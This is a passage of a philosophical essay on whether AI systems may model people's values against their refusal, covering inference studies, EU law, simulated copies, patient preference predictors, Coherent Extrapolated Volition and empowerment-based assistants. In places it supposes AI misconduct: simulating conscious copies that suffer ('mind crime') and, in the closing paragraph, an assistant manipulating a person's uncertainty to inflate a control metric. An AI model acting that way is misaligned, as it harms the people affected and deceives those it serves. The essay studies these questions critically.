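Lillehammer, in *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case*, points out that consent can be absent either because nobody asked for it or because the person refused. For example, his students might take books from his shelf without asking, or after he has told them not to borrow any. He thinks these cases clearly differ morally. This difference explains why using software to predict the choices of an unconscious patient, who cannot be asked, raises a different question from modelling Ann after she has refused.

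On Rumbold and Wilson's view, a refusal removes the excuse of ignorance. A conscientious stranger who misjudges what someone wants to keep private has grounds for regret but has not violated any right. Ann has refused, so nobody can make that mistake about her.

But her refusal has this effect only if she has authority over the matter. If she forbade her neighbours to form opinions about her garden, they could ignore her. Mainz would treat her refusal to let others draw conclusions from her public posts in much the same way. However, he says that when people withdraw consent they gave to a company such as Google, we normally take this to rule out further inferences, but not to make the earlier ones a violation. This suggests that a refusal can matter when people have an arrangement with the company, as Ann does with hers.

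Consent can also cover less than it seems to. Lillehammer remarks that if he lets a student take "some" of his books, she does not have permission to take them all, even though logicians count "all" as a case of "some". Similarly, if Ann agreed to let her assistant learn her preferences "to improve its answers", she did not agree to let it build a complete model of the trade-offs she would make. Asking her repeatedly may not help. Lillehammer notes that seeking consent can be manipulative when the other person is anxious about saying no, and that much of the consent people give online is close to meaningless.

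### What machines can infer

The argument matters in practice because machines can infer a lot about people from what they write. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal attributes such as location, income and sex. The first guess of the best model they tested, GPT-4, was right about 85% of the time, judged against labels that human readers had inferred from the same comments. Models have improved greatly since then.

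Values and attitudes seem harder to infer than attributes like these. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues recorded two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted their answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But in 2025 Tianyi Peng and colleagues built models of individual people from long questionnaires and tested them in 19 further studies. The models predicted people's responses with about 75% accuracy, which was no better than models given only demographic facts such as age and sex. Detailed personal information improved the correlation between the models' answers and people's own, but only to about 0.2, and these systems were still far from representing anyone's utility function.

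Errors also matter morally when a company models many people. Suppose it uses a model that is right 90% of the time to find which of a million people hold a conviction that 1% of them share. The model will correctly identify 9,000 of the 10,000 who hold it and wrongly identify 99,000 of the 990,000 who don't, so eleven of every twelve people it identifies do not hold the conviction. A friend who guesses wrongly about Ann can ask her, but most of these people will never know there is an error to correct.

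In 2019 the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" in response to such problems. It would cover high-risk inferences, such as those that invade someone's privacy or could damage her reputation. A company would have to explain in advance why the data were an acceptable basis for the inference, why it needed the inference, and how reliable its methods were. People could also challenge the result. This would protect them from careless or irrelevant conclusions, but an accurate model of Ann's values, made for a good purpose, might meet all these requirements, and the right would not let her simply refuse to be modelled.

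EU law partly allows people to refuse. The General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, including her preferences, interests and behaviour. Profiling does not always require consent, because a company can sometimes rely on its own "legitimate interests" instead. Ann can then object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. If the profiling is for direct marketing, the company must always stop when she objects. The Regulation gives stronger protection to data about political and religious beliefs, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes data that reveal them only indirectly. Separate rules restrict fully automated decisions with serious effects, and the European Commission proposed amending these rules in November 2025. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned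 systems that infer individuals' political opinions or religious beliefs from biometric data such as their faces, but not from what they write. The Regulation does not stop Ann's friend from guessing her values, because it exempts purely personal activities.

### Scale, power and purpose

One objection is that people model each other constantly, and social life would be impossible if they did not. A good host, for example, guesses what his guests would enjoy. If this is harmless, it is hard to see why a machine should not do the same, only better.

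Part of the reply is that the scale differs. The host needs to know about food and conversation for one evening, while an ambitious value learner tries to find out how Ann ranks everything she might ever face, and to do the same for everybody else. People also usually model each other. Ann knows roughly what her friend can see, guesses about him in turn, and chooses what to show him. Rumbold and Wilson adopt the philosopher Andrei Marmor's idea that privacy protects a reasonable measure of control over how we present ourselves to others. Nobody has complete control, because others will always form their own impressions. But someone who faces a complete model of herself has almost none, since she can no longer present herself differently to her employer and her sister.

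Another objection is that an inference takes nothing from her. Mainz notes that information, unlike land, is something one person can normally have without leaving less for anyone else. Ann has the same values after the company has learned them. But her position in relation to the company may be weaker. Suppose an employer would pay up to £50,000 for her work and she would accept anything above £40,000. If neither knows the other's limit, they may settle on £45,000. If the employer knows hers, it can offer £40,001. She would then get £4,999 less, although the employer took nothing from her except the secrecy of her limit.

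The objector can answer that the employer wronged Ann by using its knowledge unfairly, not by acquiring it. If so, a company that never exploited her would not wrong her. This is perhaps the most serious objection, because it explains nearly all the complaints people make about profiling. But it does not easily explain the keyhole case, where the colleagues who listen seem to wrong the man even if they never repeat a word and treat him more kindly afterwards.

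The purpose of the modelling also matters, but a benevolent purpose is not enough to show that the modelling wrongs no one. The Samaritans, for example, wanted to prevent suicides. Menges imagines a woman who deeply wants to be a philosopher, and a friend who believes she would make a mediocre philosopher but a perfect judge. He thinks it would be disrespectful for the friend to secretly delete her applications to philosophy programmes, even if the friend were right about her talents. He thinks it would also be disrespectful to reveal her hard childhood against her wishes, even if she would be better off with more people knowing about it.

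A purpose can still justify an infringement. In Rumbold and Wilson's example, a detective's investigation may entitle him to learn some of a suspect's secrets and share them with certain colleagues, but not to learn everything or tell the public. Menges allows that strangers could be justified in reading his email if it were the only way to prevent doomsday. Some supporters of ambitious value learning think that without an AI with the right values there will be a catastrophe, so they could claim this justification for modelling Ann against her will. But they would have to show that there was no other way to prevent the catastrophe, and that preventing it required learning her values in particular.

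A person can also help someone while choosing not to find out about their private life. Rumbold and Wilson quote the writer Jane Jacobs on Joe Cornacchia, who ran a delicatessen in her New York neighbourhood and kept spare keys for local people. They trusted him because he wished them well and thought it was none of his business whom they let into their homes. If he had studied his customers closely enough to predict every visitor, he might have been more useful to them, but they would have had less reason to give him their keys.

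### Copies in simulated worlds

*What is ambitious value learning?* describes an idealised setting where a learner can watch people with false memories in simulated worlds. A further problem is that if the learner does this by running a detailed copy of Ann, it has to create someone in order to observe her.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for wrongs that an AI commits inside its own computations. To study human psychology, an AI might simulate people in such detail that they were conscious, make them suffer, and delete them afterwards. Whether a simulation could be conscious is disputed. If it could, the most informative experiments about Ann would include some of the most harmful to her simulated copies. To learn how much she would give up to save a child, the learner might have to make a copy believe that her child was dying. Even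 ordinary questions, such as how she felt about her career, could require many copies. Ann's ten jobs gave 5,120 combinations of a job and an option set, and a learner that tested each one separately would create and delete 5,120 conscious copies of her.

A copy of a person could have grounds for complaint even in a pleasant world, because she could be deceived about her situation. Benn objected to secretly watching a person because it makes one of her beliefs about her situation false. A copy with false memories is wrong about much more, including where she is, what has happened to her and whether the people she loves exist, so every choice she makes is based on a deception.

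Suppose Ann agrees to all this in advance. Lillehammer mentions that one person can sometimes consent for another, as when adults decide about an infant's medical treatment or a client authorises an agent. Neither case fits, because the copy is as competent as Ann and has appointed no agent. One could reply that the copy was Ann until the moment of copying, so Ann's consent was also the copy's. This reply is most plausible if, as Shah suggests, the copy starts from Ann as she is now, with all her real memories. The copy might then remember agreeing. But people can normally withdraw from an experiment, and the copy cannot if she doesn't know she is in one.

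Ann's consent is a less convincing basis for creating a copy of her the more the copy's life differs from hers. One of Shah's readers argued that different experiences make a different person. If so, a copy who remembers growing up in another country and religion is someone else, and Ann's agreement does not apply to them. But a value learner needs such copies to find out how Ann would respond to lives unlike her own.

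None of this arises if the simulations only define what the AI should do, as Shah intended, because a definition can refer to what Ann would do in some situation without anyone putting her there. A real system would have to estimate what she would do, and it might manage with a model too crude to be conscious, though less accurately. If it did use conscious copies, it could tell each of them the truth and ask for her consent. But a copy who knew that her memories were false would no longer behave like someone who had lived that life, so the learner would lose the evidence it had created her to provide.

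## When an objection to being modelled is discovered too late

Ann told the company in advance that she didn't want it to model her values, but most people won't have said whether they object. An AI that is supposed to respect their wishes has to find out. As the critic in the 2019 exchange pointed out, if it does so by modelling everyone, it has already done what the objectors didn't want. How serious this is depends on how many people object, how much they mind, and whether the AI could have found out another way.

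### What asking first is worth

Suppose 10% of people object to being modelled. Modelling someone who doesn't object makes her better off by 1, because the AI can serve her better, and modelling someone who objects makes her worse off by 5. If the AI models everyone, the average effect per person is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

Now suppose the AI asks everyone first, which costs each person 0.1 in time and annoyance, and leaves the objectors alone. The average is then

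0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8

Both policies benefit the same 90% of people, so the choice between them depends only on the expected harm to objectors and the cost of asking. If q is the proportion who object, h the harm to each of them and c the cost of asking one person, then asking is better whenever

q × h > c

With these numbers, asking is better if more than 2% of people object. If the AI can't ask, modelling everyone is better than modelling nobody only if fewer than one in six people object.

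This assumes that people's answers are reliable. Suppose 40% of objectors click "agree" without reading the question, and 20% of those who wouldn't have minded never reply, which the AI treats as a refusal. Asking then yields 0.72 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.42, hardly better than modelling everyone without asking.

The calculation also lets benefits to some people make up for harm to others. If only 1% of people objected, the expected harm would be 0.05, less than the burden of asking, so the AI would model everyone without asking. Darwall holds that a person's authority doesn't depend on how much she cares. On that view, sparing ninety-nine people a brief question doesn't justify taking the decision away from the hundredth.

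### Understanding the answer

Asking for consent still requires some modelling. If Ann replies "I suppose so", the AI has to work out whether she agrees or is reluctantly giving in. To judge whether her consent is informed, it has to estimate what she thinks she is consenting to. She might object to these inferences too. The AI could ask permission to interpret her answer, but then it would have to interpret that reply too, and so on.

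This regress can stop early because understanding a reply takes much less modelling than working out everything Ann cares about. Suppose this smaller amount of modelling harms an objector by 0.5 instead of 5. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per person, while asking another question would lower the result by 0.1. The AI should therefore stop asking, under the same rule that required it to ask before modelling people, and the average result is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. People who answer a question also normally expect whoever asked it to try to understand them.

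Checking whether consent is informed is harder to limit, because a more thorough check needs a fuller model of the person. One solution is for the AI to check only when someone agrees, and to accept every refusal, however confused. If it also checked refusals, it might build a detailed model of Ann to decide whether she really objected to being modelled. Accepting every refusal means that some people will refuse by mistake and lose a benefit of 1, but wrongly modelling someone who objects does her a harm of 5.

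### Defaults, shallow models and deletion

When asking is impossible or too expensive, an AI could use population data. A survey of volunteers can show how many people object without anyone modelling the rest. Suppose 2% of people object in one half of the population and 18% object in the other. Modelling the first group has an average effect of 0.98 − 0.1 = 0.88, while modelling the second has an average effect of 0.82 − 0.9 = −0.08. If the AI models only the first group, the average over the whole population is 0.44. This is only slightly better than the 0.40 from modelling everyone, because group membership is a weak predictor of who objects.

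An AI system could instead start with a shallow model that estimates only whether a person would object to being modelled in detail, perhaps from her privacy settings. Suppose 10% of people object, and detailed modelling benefits each non-objector by 1 and harms each objector by 5. If the shallow model identifies 80% of objectors and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, and the system models only the people who aren't flagged, the average net benefit per person is 0.81 − 0.1 = 0.71. If running the shallow model also harms each objector by 0.5, the average falls to 0.66. Designers could make the shallow model more accurate by giving it more information about each person, but it would then become more like the detailed model that people object to.

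The AI could also model everyone, find the objectors, and delete its models of them. How well this works depends on whether inferring someone's values is itself wrong. If all the harm comes from keeping and using the model, prompt deletion prevents it and the average is 0.9. If all the harm comes from the inference, deletion is too late and the average is still 0.4. If the inference accounts for 1 of the 5 units of harm, deletion and asking both average 0.8.

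Deletion is also harder if the company has used Ann's data to train a model that serves other people. A separate file about her is easy to erase, but Marchegiani (2026) notes in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that training data become spread throughout a language model's parameters.

| Method | Average effect per person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model everyone | 0.4 | Harms every objector |
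| Ask first | 0.8, or 0.42 with the unreliable answers | Some people can't answer or don't read the question |
| Use group defaults | 0.44 | Ignores differences within a group |
| Use a shallow model | 0.66 to 0.71 | Needs more information about people to become more accurate |
| Model everyone, then delete | 0.4 to 0.9 | Can't undo the inference, and may miss some objectors |

An AI could combine these methods, for instance by asking everyone who can answer and using defaults for those who can't.

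### Predicting what patients would choose

Doctors already face this problem with patients who are unconscious or too confused to decide. Nobody can ask these patients which treatment they want, or how they would like others to work that out. A relative usually has to choose as the patient would have chosen, which is called substituted judgement. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a review in which relatives and other surrogates misjudged people's preferences in about a third of hypothetical cases. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically better.

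In 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* found that predictions based on what most people want in a given situation were about as accurate as relatives' guesses. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, examined whether a more refined Patient Preference Predictor was feasible. Researchers would survey many people about characteristics such as age and religion, and about the treatments they would want in various situations. A program would then use the correlations to estimate what a particular patient would choose. Rid and Wendler suggested that doctors and relatives could discuss the prediction, follow it unless a relative objected, or follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it conflicted with the patient's values.

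In the personalised version that Earp and colleagues proposed, engineers would further train a language model on material such as the patient's emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires, so that doctors could query it about her likely wishes. They describe a woman of 26 in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive by tube feeding. The original predictor might predict that most young women like her would refuse, while a model trained on her own writing might predict that she would accept.

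A prototype now exists, though it uses other machine-learning methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on health and ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. In five-fold cross-validation, average accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' answers better than the participants' partners did.

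This is a real result, but it concerns one hypothetical question. An accuracy of 70.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how many people gave the more common answer. If 65% had wanted resuscitation, a program that always predicted yes would have been right 65% of the time. No one can fully check such a predictor on the patients it is meant for. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out that even patients who recover may not give the answer they would have given before they fell ill.

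### The objection from higher-order preferences

People can also have preferences about how others predict their preferences. Mainz (2022) bases an objection on this in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*. His example is Adam, who hasn't spoken to his mother for years and feels strongly that she should have no say in his treatment if he can't decide for himself.

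Adam then has a severe brain haemorrhage. His mother thinks he would refuse life support, and his other relatives think he would want it. His mother is right, but Adam has never told anyone his preference. If the doctors exclude his mother, as he would wish, they will follow the other relatives and keep him on life support, which he would refuse. If they use an accurate predictor instead, he will get the treatment decision he would have wanted, whatever he thinks of the method. Mainz argues that without evidence of how strongly a patient holds each preference, there is no principled reason to put the preference about treatment before the preference about method.

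In a survey on the original predictor, about 15% of people didn't want doctors to use it for them. Mainz argues that if the same percentage would refuse life support, supporters of the predictor probably wouldn't let the majority's preference decide everyone's treatment by default. He asks why they should treat preferences about using the predictor differently. His comparison shows that a majority in favour doesn't establish what a particular patient wants. However, doctors must still decide how to proceed when they know nothing about a patient's attitude to prediction, and not using the predictor is also a default.

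Doctors could try to predict which patients would object, but the best way to predict this for Adam may be to use the predictor itself, and he could object to that too. This is the same regress that Ann's answer produced, except that Adam can't stop it by speaking. Mainz concedes that the regress may not be infinite, because people probably care less about each further level. He also cites a study suggesting that most patients care more about which treatment they receive than about how others choose it, though many still care a lot about the method.

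The objection applies equally to a relative who tries to guess what Adam wants. Doctors could avoid it by ignoring Adam's preferences and doing what they think is best for him, but that would disregard his autonomy altogether. Mainz therefore favours continuing to use the predictor while looking for better ways to respect patients' preferences about it.

Earp and colleagues reply that people could decide in advance whether they want a personalised predictor and which data it may use. Someone who does not want a program to read her social media posts could fill in a questionnaire instead. They also suggest that the predictor might infer a patient's preferences about the method from her data. This would help with many questions, such as how much she wants her family involved, but it fails if she objects to anyone using those data, because the program would have to read material such as her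 emails before it could detect the objection.

For patients who have left no instructions, Earp and colleagues listed four possibilities without choosing between them:

- get permission from a relative or other representative;
- use only public information that data protection law leaves unrestricted;
- go ahead without consent;
- do not use the predictor.

Their 2026 paper is more definite. It recommends that hospitals initially use such a system only to support decisions, and only with explicit consent from the patient or a representative for each type of data. This leaves a gap in a case like Adam's, because if the law makes his mother his representative, she will decide whether the program may read his emails, although he wanted her to have no say.

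### Other objections from autonomy

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected that the original predictor treats a patient's preferences as if statistics about similar people determined them, when she can form and revise them for reasons. He compared it to a legal puzzle in which a blue bus kills a man and one company owns 99% of the blue buses in town. Many lawyers think this figure alone shouldn't make the company liable. Defenders reply that using the predictor doesn't require assuming that a patient's age or birthplace causes her preferences, and that doctors can consider other evidence about her. When a patient has no relatives and has left no instructions, there may be no better evidence than its prediction.

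A related objection is that the predictor relies on facts the patient wouldn't have considered. The personalised version partly answers this, because it can draw on what she wrote. Another is that the predictor can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues argue in response that a relative can help a doctor respect a grandfather's wishes about life support without understanding why he has them. They add that a predictor could cite evidence for people to assess, such as an old email in which he said he would never want to live in a certain condition.

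Marchegiani doubts that a personalised predictor would add anything. If the patient's files contain a relevant statement, people should read it directly, with its date and context. If there is no such statement, the language model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's writing, and its output will seem to express her views. Marchegiani would use AI to search for relevant statements and present them word for word. If Adam had once written to a friend that his mother should have no say, such a search could find the sentence without modelling his values. It would still involve searching his private messages, so it would still need permission.

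Funer and Hempeler argue that even a very accurate prediction has less authority than a decision the patient made in advance. They draw on Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's view that a written instruction about future treatment is an act of will as well as evidence of what someone would choose. A refusal to be modelled is an act in the same sense. Before Ann refuses, the company can only estimate the probability that she would mind. After she refuses, it can't treat her refusal as one more piece of data to be outweighed by a prediction that she would be happy with the results.

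In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues reply that they think the personalised predictor should look for treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, even when she would have chosen differently out of fear or weakness of will. For example, they wouldn't reject drugs given through a needle just because a morbid fear of needles would have led her to refuse them. But if a system applied the same reasoning to people who refuse to be modelled, it could dismiss their refusal as an irrational fear of AI. A designer who accepts the reasoning about needles therefore needs a separate rule for refusals to be modelled.

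The same paper mentions a suggestion that avoids much of the problem. The predictor could draft instructions for future treatment while a person can still decide. She would agree to the modelling before it started, and correct or approve the draft before anyone used it. This wouldn't help patients who have already lost the ability to decide, but they are a small share of the people whose values an ambitious value learner would try to learn.

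### Whether people want such predictions

Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, review the main surveys. In the largest, David Wendler and colleagues asked 1,169 people to imagine that a car accident had left them unable to make decisions. Of these, 78.9% said they would want a predictor used if it made them more likely to receive the treatment they wanted, and 15.2% said they would not.

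Most supporters of the predictor wanted it to have a limited role. About 54% of all respondents wanted their families to receive the prediction, 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and only 7% wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected. Someone who agrees to a prediction may therefore not want it to determine their care. The survey asked about the original predictor, so it doesn't show how many people would let a program study their emails.

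We can use these figures to test a policy of using the predictor by default. If it benefits each willing person by 1 and harms each unwilling person by 5, as before, and we leave out those who gave no clear answer, the average effect is 0.789 − 0.152 × 5 ≈ 0.03, so the harm almost cancels out the benefit. The 5 is invented, and if it were 2, the average would be about 0.49. The surveys show how many people object, but to choose a default for patients who can't answer, we would also need to know how strongly people object.

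Refolo and colleagues also describe interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients, of whom 21 favoured the predictor and 5 opposed it. Some feared that hospitals would use it to limit expensive treatment, or that it would be biased against minorities. German doctors in another survey worried that an AI couldn't explain its predictions and would neglect patients' individuality, although they also saw advantages, such as greater objectivity.

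### Refusal when an AI learns everyone's values

If Ann refuses to let an AI model her medical preferences, doctors can still treat her in other ways. Refusal has worse consequences for her when an AI learns the values of all humanity and acts on the result, because it will change the world she lives in whether or not she takes part. The AI can either model her anyway, which overrides her refusal, or leave her out, which removes her influence over decisions that affect her.

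The people who refuse to be modelled are also likely to differ from everyone else. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to monitor all public places in a town of 100 people. Ninety would each gain 1 from the extra safety, and ten would each lose 12 because they hate being watched. The total effect is 90 − 120 = −30, so the AI should not monitor these places. But if the ten have refused to be modelled because they hate being watched, the AI leaves their losses out of the calculation, finds a gain of 90, and goes ahead.

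In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made the best-known proposal for learning the values of humanity as a whole. Under *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky added that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated", so it would take account of higher-order preferences, including a wish not to have one's values extrapolated without permission. But the AI would discover that wish by extrapolating, so it would have modelled all of humanity before learning that anyone objected.

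Yudkowsky also thought it should be easier for people's wishes to block an outcome than to bring one about. That could protect a minority who hated surveillance, provided the AI knew how they felt. He wanted to include everyone partly to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. Leaving out those who refused to be modelled would give them that motive, since they would have to live with a result in which their wishes didn't count.

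Discussion of the proposal has focused more on who should be included than on people who want to be left out. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether it should cover embryos and patients with severe dementia or in a permanent vegetative state, and Adrià Moret has argued that it should include animals that can feel. None of these can give or refuse consent, so the question is whether their interests justify including them without it. A competent adult who refuses also has an interest in the outcome, but she has decided not to take part in the process.

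An AI could estimate the missing values from other people's. If it assumes that the ten refusers resemble the other ninety, it will estimate a gain of 100 from monitoring the town, which is further from the truth than leaving them out. It might instead persuade one of the ten to take part, then count her value ten times. If she loses 12 like the others, the total is correct. But the person who agrees is probably the one who minds least. If she loses only 6, the AI will calculate 90 − 60 = 30 and start monitoring.

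For some decisions, the AI could exempt anyone who refuses to be modelled. It could leave Ann to choose her own job or doctor without knowing what she wants. This doesn't work for decisions people have to share, such as how to police a town or how much to spend on preventing a pandemic.

The refusers could also state their views on a particular decision, as voters do, without letting the AI model the values behind them. Suppose each may report any effect between −10 and +10. If the ten all report −10, the total is 90 − 100 = −10 and the AI correctly leaves the town unmonitored. However, the AI can't check whether they are exaggerating, and the other ninety now have a reason to refuse modelling and report +10. If they all do, the total is 900 − 100 = 800 and monitoring goes ahead. The AI would then know how many people were on each side but not how much they cared, and it needed to know that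 to avoid harming the ten.

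## Helping someone without learning all their values

An AI had to know how much the ten people who hated surveillance minded it in order to protect them, and they had refused to let it find out. For many tasks, a system may not need to know that much about people. Researchers have proposed three designs that build in respect for autonomy instead of hoping that an AI will learn to value it. The first makes an AI wait for a person's informed consent, the second makes it increase her control over her surroundings, and the third keeps it outside certain boundaries unless she lets it in.

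### A robot that waits for consent

The robot in the 2019 sketch acts only when it is confident that its owner wants the action and understands the consequences. Otherwise it sits still, which does not break its rule because the owner put it there.

Suppose Ann buys one of these robots. It has to watch her to tell what she consents to, and she might not have consented to being watched. The packaging therefore carries prominent warnings, so the robot can assume that she probably knows about this and accepts it. If it concludes that she doesn't understand, it may switch itself off. It then waits until it is confident that she has read the instruction booklet. After that, she can give it commands, but it isn't allowed to ask what she means by them or warn her about their consequences until she agrees to discuss them. If she never agrees, it will often do nothing and not explain why. She can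 also invite it to talk about how they could work together, which lets it ask what she likes and where she needs help.

The robot must not use that conversation to ask whatever would reveal most about Ann's values, as an ambitious value learner would, because someone who agrees to talk about household tasks does not expect a stream of probing questions about her private life. It must also be careful about what it infers, since Ann might accidentally reveal enough for it to work out something she wants to keep private. Even asking whether a subject is off limits could be an intrusion, so the robot may have to wait for her to raise it. The sketch leaves open whether the robot could gently encourage her to open up. She might expect this, since people often do it in conversation, and the booklet could warn her about it.

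The author rejected a rule that consent must always be explicit. If the robot knows that Ann takes cream in her coffee, it should add the cream without asking. A strict rule would eventually require her to approve every movement of its arm. People can also consent with a glance, and a spoken "yes" does not count if somebody forced them to say it. But explicit consent makes misunderstandings less likely, so the author suggested that the robot should need more confidence for more important decisions, which in practice would mean asking about anything that mattered.

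We can work out how much confidence it needs. Suppose an action makes Ann better off by g if she consents to it and worse off by l if she doesn't. If p is the probability that she consents, acting benefits her on average only if

p > l / (g + l)

For cream in her coffee, g and l might both be 1, so the robot needs a probability above 0.5. For moving her savings, g might be 10 and l might be 990, so it needs a probability above 0.99. However, l includes how much Ann minds when the robot acts without permission, which a value learner struggles to infer. Designers could set the thresholds by hand, for instance by requiring 0.99 for anything involving money, but they would be wrong for some people.

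Informed consent is also hard to define. If the robot walks to the shop to buy bananas, it disturbs the air slightly, which may change which cities hurricanes destroy years later. Ann doesn't know this, but she has still given informed consent to the trip. She has not consented if the robot walks in exactly the way that will set off a series of hurricanes and cause an economic collapse. She foresaw neither result, but only the second predictably affects things that matter to her. The robot therefore needs some account of which consequences matter before it can tell whether she understands enough of them.

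Complicated plans make this harder. If a plan has ten important consequences and Ann has an independent 0.95 probability of understanding each, the probability that she understands them all is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. To raise that probability to 0.90, the robot would have to explain the plan until her probability of understanding each consequence was about 0.99.

A robot that acts only with informed consent could not look after someone who is unable to give it. If it respected a baby's autonomy absolutely, it could not change the baby's nappy. The author suggested an exception for people who cannot give informed consent, which would allow this, but saw that it might also cover adults, since an AI's actions may have consequences that no human can understand. If the robot followed people's preferences in those cases, it would act as a value learner when they were least able to check it.

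A robot also can't get consent from everyone on Earth. The author considered requiring consent only from the people an action affects. Ann's consent would then be enough for buying bananas, but an action that affected the whole future might need everybody's, and a single refusal could block it. The author did not know how to solve this.

As the author admitted, the robot must still infer what Ann believes, to tell whether her consent is informed, and what she wants, to tell whether she consents at all. It therefore needs a mistake model too. One reader replied that informed consent might still be easier to learn, because it is less complex than human values as a whole. That is plausible for single actions, since the robot has to find out whether Ann wants it to clean a window, but not how much of her income she would give up for a friendship. The same reader noted that an AI that tries to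 help people and is open to correction has a reason to become better at accepting correction, because people would want it to, whereas a robot with a slightly wrong idea of consent has no similar reason to improve it.

### Measuring control in bits

An assistant might also help Ann by giving her more control over her surroundings, without finding out what she wants to do with it. Researchers measure this control with a quantity they call empowerment:

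E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

In this formula, s is her current situation, A is her sequence of actions, and S is the situation she ends up in. I is the mutual information between A and S, which is how much knowing her actions reduces an observer's uncertainty about S. The formula takes the maximum over every way she could choose her actions, so it measures what she could do rather than what she is likely to do.

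Suppose Ann can enter any of four rooms. If she is equally likely to choose each one, an observer has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will go. Knowing her choice removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If somebody locks two of the rooms, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If a robot carries her to one of the four rooms at random, she could still end up in any of them, but her empowerment is 0 because her choice makes no difference.

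Ann's empowerment therefore differs between the two systems that handled her job applications. She has 1 bit of empowerment under the lenient system, because picking job B would get her job B. She has none under the strict system, even if she is certain to pick job A and will never find out that her choice makes no difference. But like the rankings that count options, empowerment does not measure how good the options are, so access to a broom cupboard adds as much to it as access to a library.

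### Experiments with empowering assistants

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment. They illustrated the idea with a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer her goal might wrongly open only door B. An empowering robot opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not give her more options, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

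They then simulated a person who was trying to reach a goal but was trapped by heavy blocks, which only the assistant could move. They compared the empowering assistant with assistants that inferred the goal from her movements. These are the percentages of trials in which she reached the goal:

| Type of assistant | She starts in a corner | She starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 100% |
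| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 90% | 50% |
| Increases her empowerment | 100% | 100% |

Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the goal by mistake. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither of them moved again. The empowering assistant avoided this but was slower. When the person started in the centre, she took 4.8 steps on average with it, compared with 2.57 when the assistant knew her goal was one of two places.

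Du and colleagues also tested the idea with 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a difficult video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could change the player's commands but did not know where the flags were. Computing empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so the researchers simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how much their end points varied. Players landed successfully in 17% of games with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that was also trained to increase this variation. They rated the empowering copilot higher than the ordinary one for making parts of the task easier. They also felt more in control with it on average, but that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

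The empowering copilot helped mainly by keeping the craft steady, which left players with less control over the sideways thrusters. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented players from landing, which they attributed to excessive stabilising. Empowerment also gives a copilot no reason to land, even if landing is all the player wants, because a craft on the ground can reach fewer places than one in the air.

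*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works in more complex environments. The assistant learns to predict the future with and without knowing what the person has just done. It gets a higher reward when these predictions differ more, because a larger difference means the person's action matters more. In *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, the researchers paired the assistant with a simulated player trained to imitate people. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored about 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the player's reward. The method also beat both alternatives in two other kitchens. The researchers did not test it with real people, and it requires the assistant to observe the person's actions.

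Myers and colleagues proved a link between empowerment and getting what one wants:

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

J is the average reward a person gets across all the goals she might have, β is again how reliably she chooses the better option, and e is about 2.718. Increasing E therefore raises the minimum possible value of J. The proof assumes that the person is noisily rational, that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, that she can reach every state, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. The guarantee applies only to the average across goals. If opening a door helps with 99 possible goals and ruins the hundredth, it still harms anyone who has the hundredth goal, even though it helps on average.

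The E in this result is effective empowerment, which is based on how a person actually behaves instead of the maximum over everything she could do. This makes it easier to estimate but loses the distinction between Ann's two systems. If she picks job B with probability 0.01, the lenient system gives her about 0.08 bits of effective empowerment. If she never picks B, it gives her none, just like the strict system. An assistant that could influence her might also raise her effective empowerment to 1 bit by making her so unsure about the jobs that she is equally likely to pick either.

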